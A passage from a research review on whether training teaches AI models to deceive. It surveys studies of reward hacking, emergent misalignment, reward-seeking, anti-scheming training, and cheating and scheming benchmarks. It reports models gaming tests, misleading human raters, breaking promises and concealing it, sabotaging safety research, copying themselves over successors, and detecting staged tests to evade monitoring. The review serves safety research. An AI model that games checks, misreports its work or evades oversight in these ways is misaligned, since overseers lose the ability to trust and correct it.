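Later in 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the idea on real people (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote solutions to programming problems, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program using their own tests. Participants earned more money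 for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. They chose two because people in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program. For the reading task they tried two rewards, one based on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots.

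| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more accurate in any of the three cases. Participants approved more errors even though they spent as much time as before and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test a participant wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained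 model's version passed 58.3% but often failed the participant's first test.

This looks like training that improves a model's ability to mislead people, which the hopeful argument says is rare. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found what they call major bugs in the experiments' code, which made the RLHF setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They describe their counter-evidence as partial, but think the bugs alone threaten the conclusions.

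Even without the bugs, we could learn little about ordinary RLHF from the programming reward, because rewarding a model for passing two easy tests encourages it to write programs that pass easy tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, their models became more accurate and misled people much less often. The study is better evidence of what weak grading can do than of how much harm standard training does.

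*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that graders can't tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced unless someone checks the sources, and that developers collecting human preferences usually skip this expensive step. Wen and colleagues also found that a probe almost perfect at spotting a model trained to write flawed code on purpose did little better than chance on their own models. The 2026 paper interprets such a result as the probe failing to carry over between tasks, which doesn't rule out an internal sign of the falsehood in the model. Bottman and Oblomkov had more success with a probe fitted and tested on the same puzzles.

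In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the blind spot that Lang and colleagues described. They train a monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and writes an accusation, which a separate verifier checks against the record. The agent loses reward if the record supports the accusation, and the monitor loses reward if it doesn't. With agents of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26% more than the best alternative.

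Li and colleagues prove that deception no longer benefits the agent if the monitor's errors are small and the penalties exceed what the agent gains from the rater's mistakes. Their setup resembles self-play between the agent and the monitor, which would give the agent ideal practice at deceiving if the two were evenly matched. They keep the monitor ahead by training it faster than the agent. If it fell behind, the setup could teach the agent to evade it.

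### How soon hacking takes over a run

In coding tasks, researchers can measure how quickly a rewarded shortcut spreads. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 training runs of two small Qwen models, with more than 19 million rollouts. In most runs, the model could write its own version of the function that ran the tests, a loophole that Wong and colleagues had also used. In the others, the prompt showed a few example tests, and passing just those earned full reward, so a program could succeed by listing the expected outputs without solving the problem.

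Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Runs of their larger model, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged about 210 steps, so where hacking took over, it generally took no more than a few hundred steps. The whole DeepSWE run was about that long, although it used a larger model and harder tasks.

The onset of hacking varied widely, even between repeats of the same run, and a higher starting rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. When the example tests were visible, most programs that passed only those tests were genuine but faulty attempts. Programs that plainly listed the expected outputs were much rarer, yet they eventually dominated training. A cheat can therefore start out rare and still take over if training reliably rewards it once the model finds it.

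Two techniques that help models learn difficult tasks also made hacking start sooner. Sampling more rollouts per problem makes a rare hack more likely to appear and earn reward. Putting easy problems first leaves the hard ones until later. The researchers suggest that by then, honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks the model has already found. Developers use both techniques to overcome sparse reward, so training models to do research could also make them start cheating sooner.

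Developers can postpone hacking to some extent. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the chance that a model will solve each problem, hack it or do neither. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset of hacking in the larger model with an average error of 11%, while estimates from five real runs of each setup were off by 24%. They used the simulator to choose new problem orders, which nearly doubled the time before hacking took over.

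### How often agents cheat on machine-learning tasks

Coding exercises only loosely resemble research. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents tasks closer to everyday machine-learning work. In each one, the agent had to build a program that predicts one column of a data table from the others. It could run repeated experiments and see its score on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on a hidden test set.

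In one task, several rows came from the same source, such as a device, and each source had its own quirk. An agent could look up the average for a device it had already seen, but this was useless for new devices. In the second, the public test rows were near-copies of training rows, so the agent could copy the training answers. In the third, the answers were coin flips, so any score clearly above 50% came from fitting the public answers.

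Across seven leading agents from earlier in 2026, two AI judges classified 57% of runs as reward hacking on average. The rate was 82.5% for the repeated sources, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 21%. But more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments, and its rate among the rest was 47%.

Some of these cases are debatable. The judges counted a solution as hacking if it showed the expected gap between public and hidden scores, even when ordinary optimisation had produced it. Looking up a device's past readings is also sensible if future data will come from the same devices. The runs whose instructions explicitly ruled out such shortcuts are therefore better evidence. Their hacking rate was still 54%, compared with 60% without the warning. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell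 from 62% to 38%. Requiring agents to write down whether each experiment was valid made no clear difference either.

Agents often recognised what they were doing. In 59% of the runs that both judges classed as hacking, the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid. In 43%, it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful method. When agents hacked both with and without the warning, the warning raised the share that explicitly questioned the method from 10% to 27%, though they still submitted it. Agents that did this were cheating on the score, but they hid little from anyone who read their notes.

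These rates depend heavily on the setting. In preliminary trials with a more structured research task, Prasad and colleagues saw no cheating, even when they set impossible targets. Chen and colleagues' monitored safety-research agents cheated in only 2.4% of attempts. BaitBench tested finished models without training them, so it doesn't show that earlier rewards caused the behaviour. But if a developer used public scores like these as training rewards, cheating on tasks with such a loophole would be rewarded in a large share of rollouts from the first step.

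### From a test suite to an alert overseer

To fool either a test suite or a person looking for deception, a model benefits from working out what is checked and producing something that satisfies the check without doing the task. The programming model in Wen and colleagues' experiment trained against two fixed tests, yet its wrong programs often passed different tests that people wrote. If that result survives the criticism of the study, it shows that practice against a simple grader can help a model fool human judges. However, those judges had only ten minutes and could not question the model or compare its behaviour elsewhere.

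Many of the tricks that earn reward in these experiments would fail if an alert overseer looked. Anyone who reads the code can see that a program replaces its own tests, and a prediction based on near-copies fails when someone tests it on fresh data. Practising these tricks could teach a model what graders don't check without teaching it how to withstand an investigation, which might involve keeping a false account consistent across code, data, written reasoning and later questions.

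The two skills become more alike as developers improve their graders. To stop simple tricks from earning reward, a developer might have the grader read the code, repeat the experiment and question the model about its results. Each check makes cheating harder and rarer. But any cheating that still succeeds has passed checks much like an overseer's, and training reinforces whatever let it pass.

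## What models carry over from rewarded and punished cheating

Training that rewards a cheat makes that cheat more common and may also change the model in other ways. A model rewarded for replacing its own tests might learn only that trick. It might also become more likely to cheat on tasks where cheating was never rewarded. Or it might learn reward-seeking, which means doing what it predicts the grader will reward, even when that goes against what users or developers want. Reward-seeking would make practice on test suites more relevant to deceiving people, because a model can also work out an overseer's preferences. Punishment is similarly ambiguous, since penalizing a caught lie can teach a model to be honest or to lie more carefully.

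### When rewarded hacking spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that rewarding a model for hacking can lead to misbehavior well beyond cheating on tasks. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to hack, as they expected. It also began to do things that no environment had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

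This result counts against the hopeful argument, because the model became willing to corrupt safety research without being rewarded for it. But it doesn't show that practice at hacking made the model skilled at sabotage.

Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Three other measures were more effective: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With this prompting, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. So the effect of a rewarded hack depends partly on whether the model treats it as breaking a rule.

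A year later, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested whether a model with firmly taught principles would resist. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were to prefer America and to prefer six particular cheeses. The original model had neither preference, so the researchers could use them to track how much of the constitution the model absorbed and later kept. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking its rules.

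In one set of runs, the researchers rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised answers to the same requests in plain form. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests rewritten this way rose from 8% to 82% within 60 steps. The models with a constitution reached only 60% by then, but caught up by step 120. When the researchers also kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on other prompts, the rate at step 120 was 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

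The new behaviour stayed fairly narrow. The original model also became somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests disguised as code, but hardly more likely to answer those written as stories or stated plainly.

The models with a constitution preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this for only 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the trained models of their constitution did not bring their refusals back close to the earlier level.

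Similar reasoning is common in reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, often one that treats the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. These rationales are a sign of misbehaviour, but a model that writes them openly is hiding little from an overseer who reads its reasoning.

In other runs, Khursheed and colleagues trained models in coding environments that rewarded hacking. They then gave the models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, even when about a quarter of each training step still rewarded them for following it.

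However, the constitution still reduced cheating on tasks unlike those in the training. In one such task, the model was asked to write a thank-you note and told that its score would depend on how many phrases like "grateful" it used. After hacking training, the models with a constitution cheated on such tasks about half as often as the original model, which had also gone through that training.

The constitution may also have made some cheating harder to catch. On one of the two sets of impossible tasks, AI monitors caught a smaller share of hacks by the models with a constitution, apparently because these models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to recognise.

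Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, Khursheed and colleagues found almost no severe misalignment outside the rewarded behaviour. After the hacking training, models took harmful actions only slightly more often in simulated workplaces. One model also lied more on a test of factual honesty, but ordinary bug-fixing practice increased lying too, so the hacking may not have been the cause. The two studies used different models and training methods, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. Any of these differences might explain why the misbehaviour spread further in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study.

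The remedies may also be less reliable than the Anthropic result suggests. Khursheed and colleagues cite a later experiment in which training documents presented hacking as acceptable. The documents did not prevent wider misalignment once the model learned to hack.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is harder to measure than hacking. When a grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that tries to get a high reward behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developer wants. Researchers can tell them apart only by making the model believe that the grader rewards something different from what the developer wants.

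*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader's preference. A model that is only told the preference in a prompt might not believe it, or might recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers want. When a prompt set a grader against a user, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

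The researchers instead taught models the belief through further training. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks. Another model turned this description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. The model had no behaviour to copy, because the documents described only the grader's preferences and not how AI models responded to them.

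Changing one belief was not enough, because a model that believes the grader likes single quotes might infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. Models made inferences like this in early trials. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model on opposite worlds. In one, the grader prefers single quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotes. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

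gap = (share of programs with single quotes when the grader prefers single) − (share of programs with single quotes when the grader prefers double)

In a made-up example with shares of 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model with only a general preference for single quotes would use them equally often in both worlds, so its gap would be zero. A model that follows the leadership would have a negative gap. Because the two parties always disagree, a model can't satisfy both, and a positive gap means the grader has more influence.

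When averaging over many tests, the researchers converted each share *r* to log-odds, ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), before subtracting. This avoids understating changes near 0% or 100%, where a share has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about as much as a rise from 95% to 98%.

The researchers checked the method by training three versions of a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its role poorly, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

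### How o3's honesty came to depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, none of which had received safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions of preference. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

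Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence rose during training relative to that of each of the other three parties, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have simply been more responsive to the documents in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The same method can test whether a model's honesty depends on the grader. Another experiment used two sets of documents. One described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demand honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise in order to finish the work.

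| Checkpoint of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one example from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that OpenAI's leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests and would fail an unfinished task. It promised not to use the tool, used it, and did not tell the user.

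The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to this 87% rate before it learned from any of these documents. The belief that the grader rewards finishing therefore had little effect on its behavior, but it mostly stopped breaking promises when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before in both worlds, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The researchers found the same pattern in a second scenario, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

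The 9% result is somewhat encouraging for developers. If they can reward honesty accurately, and the model expects them to, even a reward-seeking model may behave honestly on tasks like these. But this honesty depends on the model's beliefs about the grader, and could disappear if the model concludes that nobody is checking or that the checker cares more about results. In safety research, work would often go unchecked because overseers can't check every experiment.

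### From one hack to a broader habit

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether learning to hack makes a model more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained two models on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass by changing the test files. For one coding-style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that hacked, and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned the lesson more strongly.

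The documents contained nothing about changing test files, and the test measured coding style, which is unrelated to cheating. So practicing one kind of hack seems to have made the models more sensitive to graders in general.

This attention can help a model earn reward, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspected. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. As training went on, that model's internal activity differed more clearly between environments that were easier to hack and those that were harder. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

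The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run of one model family. Most of the tasks were short coding problems, far simpler than long research projects. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although this would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. Still, the results suggest that practice at deception is not entirely separate from practice at research. A training run meant to improve coding and reasoning also made the model's honesty depend more on its grader, without needing any tasks about deceiving overseers.

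These experiments mainly measure models' willingness to deceive. Promising not to use a tool and then using it takes little skill, and anyone who reads the record of the model's actions can catch it.

### Two lessons from the same penalty

Developers who find a model lying usually try to train it to stop. If they penalise every lie they catch, the model might learn never to lie, or it might learn only to avoid lies that could be caught. The number of caught lies falls towards zero in both cases, so it doesn't show which rule the model has learned.

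Detecting more lies doesn't solve the problem by itself. If overseers catch every lie, the two rules produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward throughout training, so training can't favour one over the other. If overseers miss some lies that earn more reward than honest work, training favours lying in just those cases. Some researchers therefore expect that punishment will eventually produce models that hide their misconduct. They argue that because overseers can't catch everything, training rewards models more consistently for breaking the rules only when no one would notice than for always following them.

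Models easily learn exceptions to a rule when they help predict reward, so a model may not learn the honest rule first, even if that rule is simpler. For example, a game-playing program can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue.

Another objection is that overseers only have to be good enough that the model can't systematically exploit their mistakes. This objection is strong in the short run, because a model can't lie only when unwatched unless it can detect when it is being watched. If it often misjudges this, overseers catch and penalise it, and honest work gets more reward. So punishment is more likely to teach honesty while a model is still bad at detecting oversight.

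A model that rarely lies without being caught during training also gets little reward for distinguishing lies that will be caught from lies that won't. What it learns then depends more on the habits it already had, for example from pretraining or earlier honesty training.

Developers can expose a model that behaves well only under observation by creating situations in which it wrongly believes nobody is watching. But if they also penalise the model for misbehaving in these tests, it may learn to recognise them. People who expect this compare the model to a prisoner caught trying to escape, who learns more about the guards without coming to like prison and might still leave if the guards were gone. The comparison assumes that the model already has a stable wish that punishment can't change. A prisoner's wish to be free existed before prison, whereas training can alter a model's preferences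 as well as its beliefs.

Misconduct can also come back after successful training. A developer might first train a model not to deceive, then give it far more training that rewards completing difficult tasks. The later training may override the earlier training, or the model may learn to follow the wording of the rule while still deceiving people. For example, if people reward market reports for insight and a separate program penalises invented data, the model might learn to include precise figures that the program can't check, and to cite real papers that don't support its claims. These reports would pass more often than crude inventions, and would give the model practice at misleading both the people and the program.

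Some models already take possible checks into account when they cheat. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the answers for its task. It deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The case doesn't show that punishment had taught the model to hide its cheating.

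Training against a monitor can likewise teach a model to hide its intentions instead of giving up the misbehaviour.

### Training models not to scheme

After OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to reason from written rules, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. Either lesson could explain this drop. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research, 2025) warns that such a drop could mean that the models had stopped scheming or had become better at hiding it.

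The training tasks covered only one type of misconduct, secretly breaking rules. The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations that also covered sabotage, reward hacking and deliberately poor performance. The improvement carried over to these evaluations, so the models had learned more than how to pass the training tasks.

But the models also became more likely to write that they were being tested. The share of samples with such comments rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Further experiments with o3 showed that reasoning about being tested makes covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving well because they know they are being tested.

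A rough calculation suggests a limit to how much of the improvement this explains. Suppose awareness affects only the samples in which a model mentions it, and always prevents covert action there. For o3, the 2.2-point rise in awareness could then explain at most 2.2 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions, or about a sixth. For o4-mini, the 4.6-point rise could explain at most slightly more than half of the 8.4-point fall. The real effect could be larger, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

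This awareness also grew without training against scheming. In a separate run that trained a model for capability, with no safety training, the share of samples mentioning a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. So practice at ordinary tasks may help a model recognise when it is being watched, which is the skill it would need to lie only when unobserved. At the time, this skill was unreliable. Models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and some misbehaved even when they guessed right.

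In one test, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself deliberately doing badly on another evaluation, and it was told that OpenAI would not release it if anyone discovered that it had done badly on purpose. Sometimes o3 graded the transcript honestly only because it recognised the task as an alignment test. In rare cases, it believed the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and deliberately gave the wrong grade.

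The researchers also tested whether training against scheming could suppress a goal a model already had. They first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which they called GPT-5 for realism. The model then became more likely to act covertly even in situations unrelated to that goal. Training against scheming largely suppressed the goal, but a determined search still found cases in which the model acted on it. The researchers had not trained the model to resist correction, and a model that resisted might have been harder to change.

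Additional capability training only slightly weakened the effect of o4-mini's earlier honesty training. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, and it began to treat the rules a little more as suggestions. This is some evidence against the worry that practice at difficult tasks quickly erases honesty training, but a developer's full training could be much longer. Apollo Research concluded that the method would not be enough for future models.

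### A secret habit that training removed

In a much smaller experiment, training did remove behaviour that depended on who the model was talking to. Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to give conservative political answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones. They told the model in its instructions that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users who were certain to agree, because otherwise it would be caught. A clearly conservative user therefore represented a situation in which the model could misbehave without being caught. At first, the model gave both groups the expected answer more than 99% of the time.

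The researchers tested what would happen if they could find only some of the situations in which the model misbehaved. They wrote prompts from users who liked guns but gave few other signs of being conservative, and trained the model to give these users liberal answers. After training on 16 examples, the model gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users about 85% of the time, and after 800 examples it did so 99% of the time. It had stopped treating the two groups differently, and had not become better at telling safe opportunities to misbehave from traps.

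Much of this change may have come from the model's beliefs about users. After training on the ambiguous examples, it described many clearly conservative users as liberal. The equivalent for a scheming model would be learning to suspect a trap everywhere. It would keep its aims but behave well, at least until it became confident that no one was watching.

Training on safe cases alone also helped. The researchers trained the model on 2,400 prompts from clearly liberal users, whom it already answered as they wanted. Conservative answers to conservative users then fell from nearly 100% to about 12%. But the rate fell by only 5 points when each example changed the model's weights a tenth as much. Even with the larger changes, the rate fell by only 58 points in a version from a different random start.

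In earlier experiments, by contrast, hidden behaviours survived safety training. Those behaviours were most persistent in much larger models, so scale may explain the difference. The political model also learned by imitating correct answers, was given its secret in plain words, and chose between two options. It never had to find a successful lie or weigh the reward for lying against the risk of being caught. The experiment shows that a penalty doesn't always teach concealment, but not what a capable agent would learn from reinforcement learning.

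### Low rates of cheating

Recent models from some companies rarely cheat in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

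Some of the cheating in this benchmark involves no deception. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An overseer might object mainly to the deletion or mainly to the failure to report it.

The wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, although the models differ in many ways besides their training against it. But a cheating rate of 0.8% doesn't show what a model would do if it were sure that nobody was checking, because a model that recognises the tests and cheats only elsewhere would also get a low score.

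Researchers have also tested whether models admit to cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined cybersecurity tests with explicit rules and counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. The monitor could miss cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs each. When asked afterwards, most models would not admit doing anything wrong.

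A model that denies cheating may be lying to avoid blame, or it may have persuaded itself that its action was allowed, like the models that used arguments to get around their constitution. The denials alone don't show which is true. Both are a problem for an overseer who relies on a model's own account of an experiment.

Tests can also miss serious misconduct. After its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests of this behaviour, including one in which the model can't reach its goal without breaking the rules. Anthropic tentatively attributes a later improvement to changes in its reinforcement learning and alignment training.

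Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour. Unlike a penalty, this leaves the model less to gain from cheating, and so less reason to learn to hide it. But developers have to notice which environments reward cheating, and Anthropic expects reducing reward hacking to become harder as models advance.

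## Deception skill that needs no training of its own

The hopeful argument depends on models learning to deceive mainly by being rewarded for it. If a model can learn most of the skill in other ways, how often its lies earn reward is a poor guide to when it will be able to lie well.

The survey *AI Deception* lists three abilities that a system needs to deceive: understanding the world and its own situation, planning ahead, and carrying out the plan. Developers train models in all three for ordinary reasons, since an agent that can't plan or notice what is going on around it is little use as a researcher. Pretraining data also includes novels, trial transcripts and accounts of fraud, which show how people lie and how other people catch them.

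### Skilled play without practice

Social deduction games give a rough measure of how well models deceive before anyone trains them to. In these games, a few players have secret roles, and the rest try to identify them through discussion and voting. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a text version of the video game of the same name, in which two impostors kill other players while pretending to do chores, and five crewmates try to finish their chores or vote the impostors out. The researchers gave 18 models the rules, but no examples of deception or suggestion that they should lie, and the models worked out for themselves that an impostor has to deceive.

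Over 2,054 games, each model earned two Elo ratings, the kind chess players have, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. If an impostor's rating is *I* and the crewmates' average is *C*, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*C* − *I*)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Reasoning models that had gone through reinforcement learning on tasks, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the others. As crewmates, they were only about as good as smaller models and models without this training. R1's training centred on problems like mathematics and programming, so its skill as an impostor probably came from pretraining or from better general reasoning.

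The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other improvements in the newer models. An impostor can also win by timing its kills well, which has little to do with lying. But *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a 2023 study of a similar game that found stronger models deceived better mainly because they argued more persuasively, not because they acted differently.

*MINDGAMES* (2026), an account of a contest between AI agents, describes how one team improved its agent for the game Mafia in stages. The team added better records of the discussion, explicit reasoning about other players' beliefs and aims, and advice drawn from the agent's past games. The agent's win rate as a villager, who has to find the liars, rose from 16% to 60%. As a member of the Mafia, it won 88–96% of the time at every stage, including before the improvements. The rules explain part of that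 lead, because only the Mafia know who everyone is.

Models can also improve at deception without any change to their weights. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities and limits, and GPT-4o, playing the client, chose a winner based on what the agents told it. When their instructions didn't mention deception, six leading models still made at least one false claim in 84–94% of single-round contests, but they won no more than 10% of those contests. The agents then read the record of one session and rewrote their own instructions. When the instructions allowed deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 12% to 56% and lied more often.

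This is a weak spot in the argument from sparse reward, which concerns what a model can learn from a score. A written record of the conversation may show which step of a lie failed, which a single number doesn't, and an agent that keeps notes can use that information next time. However, the client couldn't check any claims, so the agents only had to learn what sounds good to GPT-4o.

More reasoning didn't make the lies more effective either. Permission to deceive raised the share of GPT-5's turns containing a falsehood from 64% to 78%, while its win rate rose from 6% to 8%. After the rewriting step, GPT-5 won less often than Qwen3-Max, a non-reasoning model.

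### Stronger models in tests of scheming

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025) compares older and newer models on tests closer to the worry that models will deceive their overseers. In-context scheming is scheming toward a goal the model finds in its instructions or surroundings. In one test, a model whose goal conflicts with its operator's plans can copy itself over the model due to replace it. In another test, the model can avoid losing an ability by deliberately doing badly on an exam.

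More capable models schemed more often on average, but the results varied wildly between tasks, and on some a more capable model schemed significantly less. The methods also became more elaborate. In one run, an early version of Claude Opus 4 forged a "legally binding" company commitment with signatures from regulators and shareholders, hid copies of itself, and wrote a program to keep restoring its preferred settings. Apollo thinks the plan would probably have failed even in the simple test environment, partly because the model had scheduled the program incorrectly.

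These rates are a poor measure of skill. Apollo had originally told models to pursue their goal above everything else, hoping that this would override their own inclinations so that the tests measured only ability. It no longer thinks the two can be separated so neatly. A model that schemes in 70% of runs isn't necessarily better at scheming than one that schemes in 30%, since it might just be more willing. A rate above zero does show that the model can recognise scheming as a useful strategy.

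Apollo's comparison of an early version of Opus 4 with the released version illustrates the difficulty. When given a mild goal or no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one. When the instructions strongly emphasized the goal, the overall rates did not differ significantly. We would expect this pattern if later training had made the model less willing to scheme without changing its ability to do so, but other explanations also fit.

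General reasoning may even make models less inclined to deceive. In the everyday scenarios of *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models were more honest when they reasoned before answering, and small disturbances to a deceptive answer tended to turn it into an honest one. But automated raters that read the reasoning could predict no better than chance whether the model would recommend deception.

Apollo's tests also show how models can detect oversight. Many models checked the size of the file supposedly containing their successor. In early versions of the test, the file was far too small to hold a model, and they concluded that the situation was implausible. Others noticed that the computer's date made no sense. Apollo had to fix its tests several times because of this. Models explicitly recognised a test and acted on that in fewer than 1% of cases, but careful engineers routinely check a file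 after copying it, and the same habit that helps an agent avoid ruining an experiment also helps it notice when a situation has been staged.

That would help explain why a model trained only for capability came to mention tests more often. A model that works on safety research would learn still more about oversight, because improving a monitor requires knowing what monitors check for.

### Persuading people

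Persuasion and deception overlap, but a model can do either without the other. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as changing minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, in contrast to manipulation, which works by deceiving them. A model can persuade someone using only true statements, and it can deceive an overseer without arguing, for instance by leaving a failed run out of a report. It needs both skills to keep someone believing a lie during a conversation.

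In such conversations, models are now more persuasive than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran almost 19,000 text conversations with about 6,900 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and researched them for about eight hours each. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a test with real money, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

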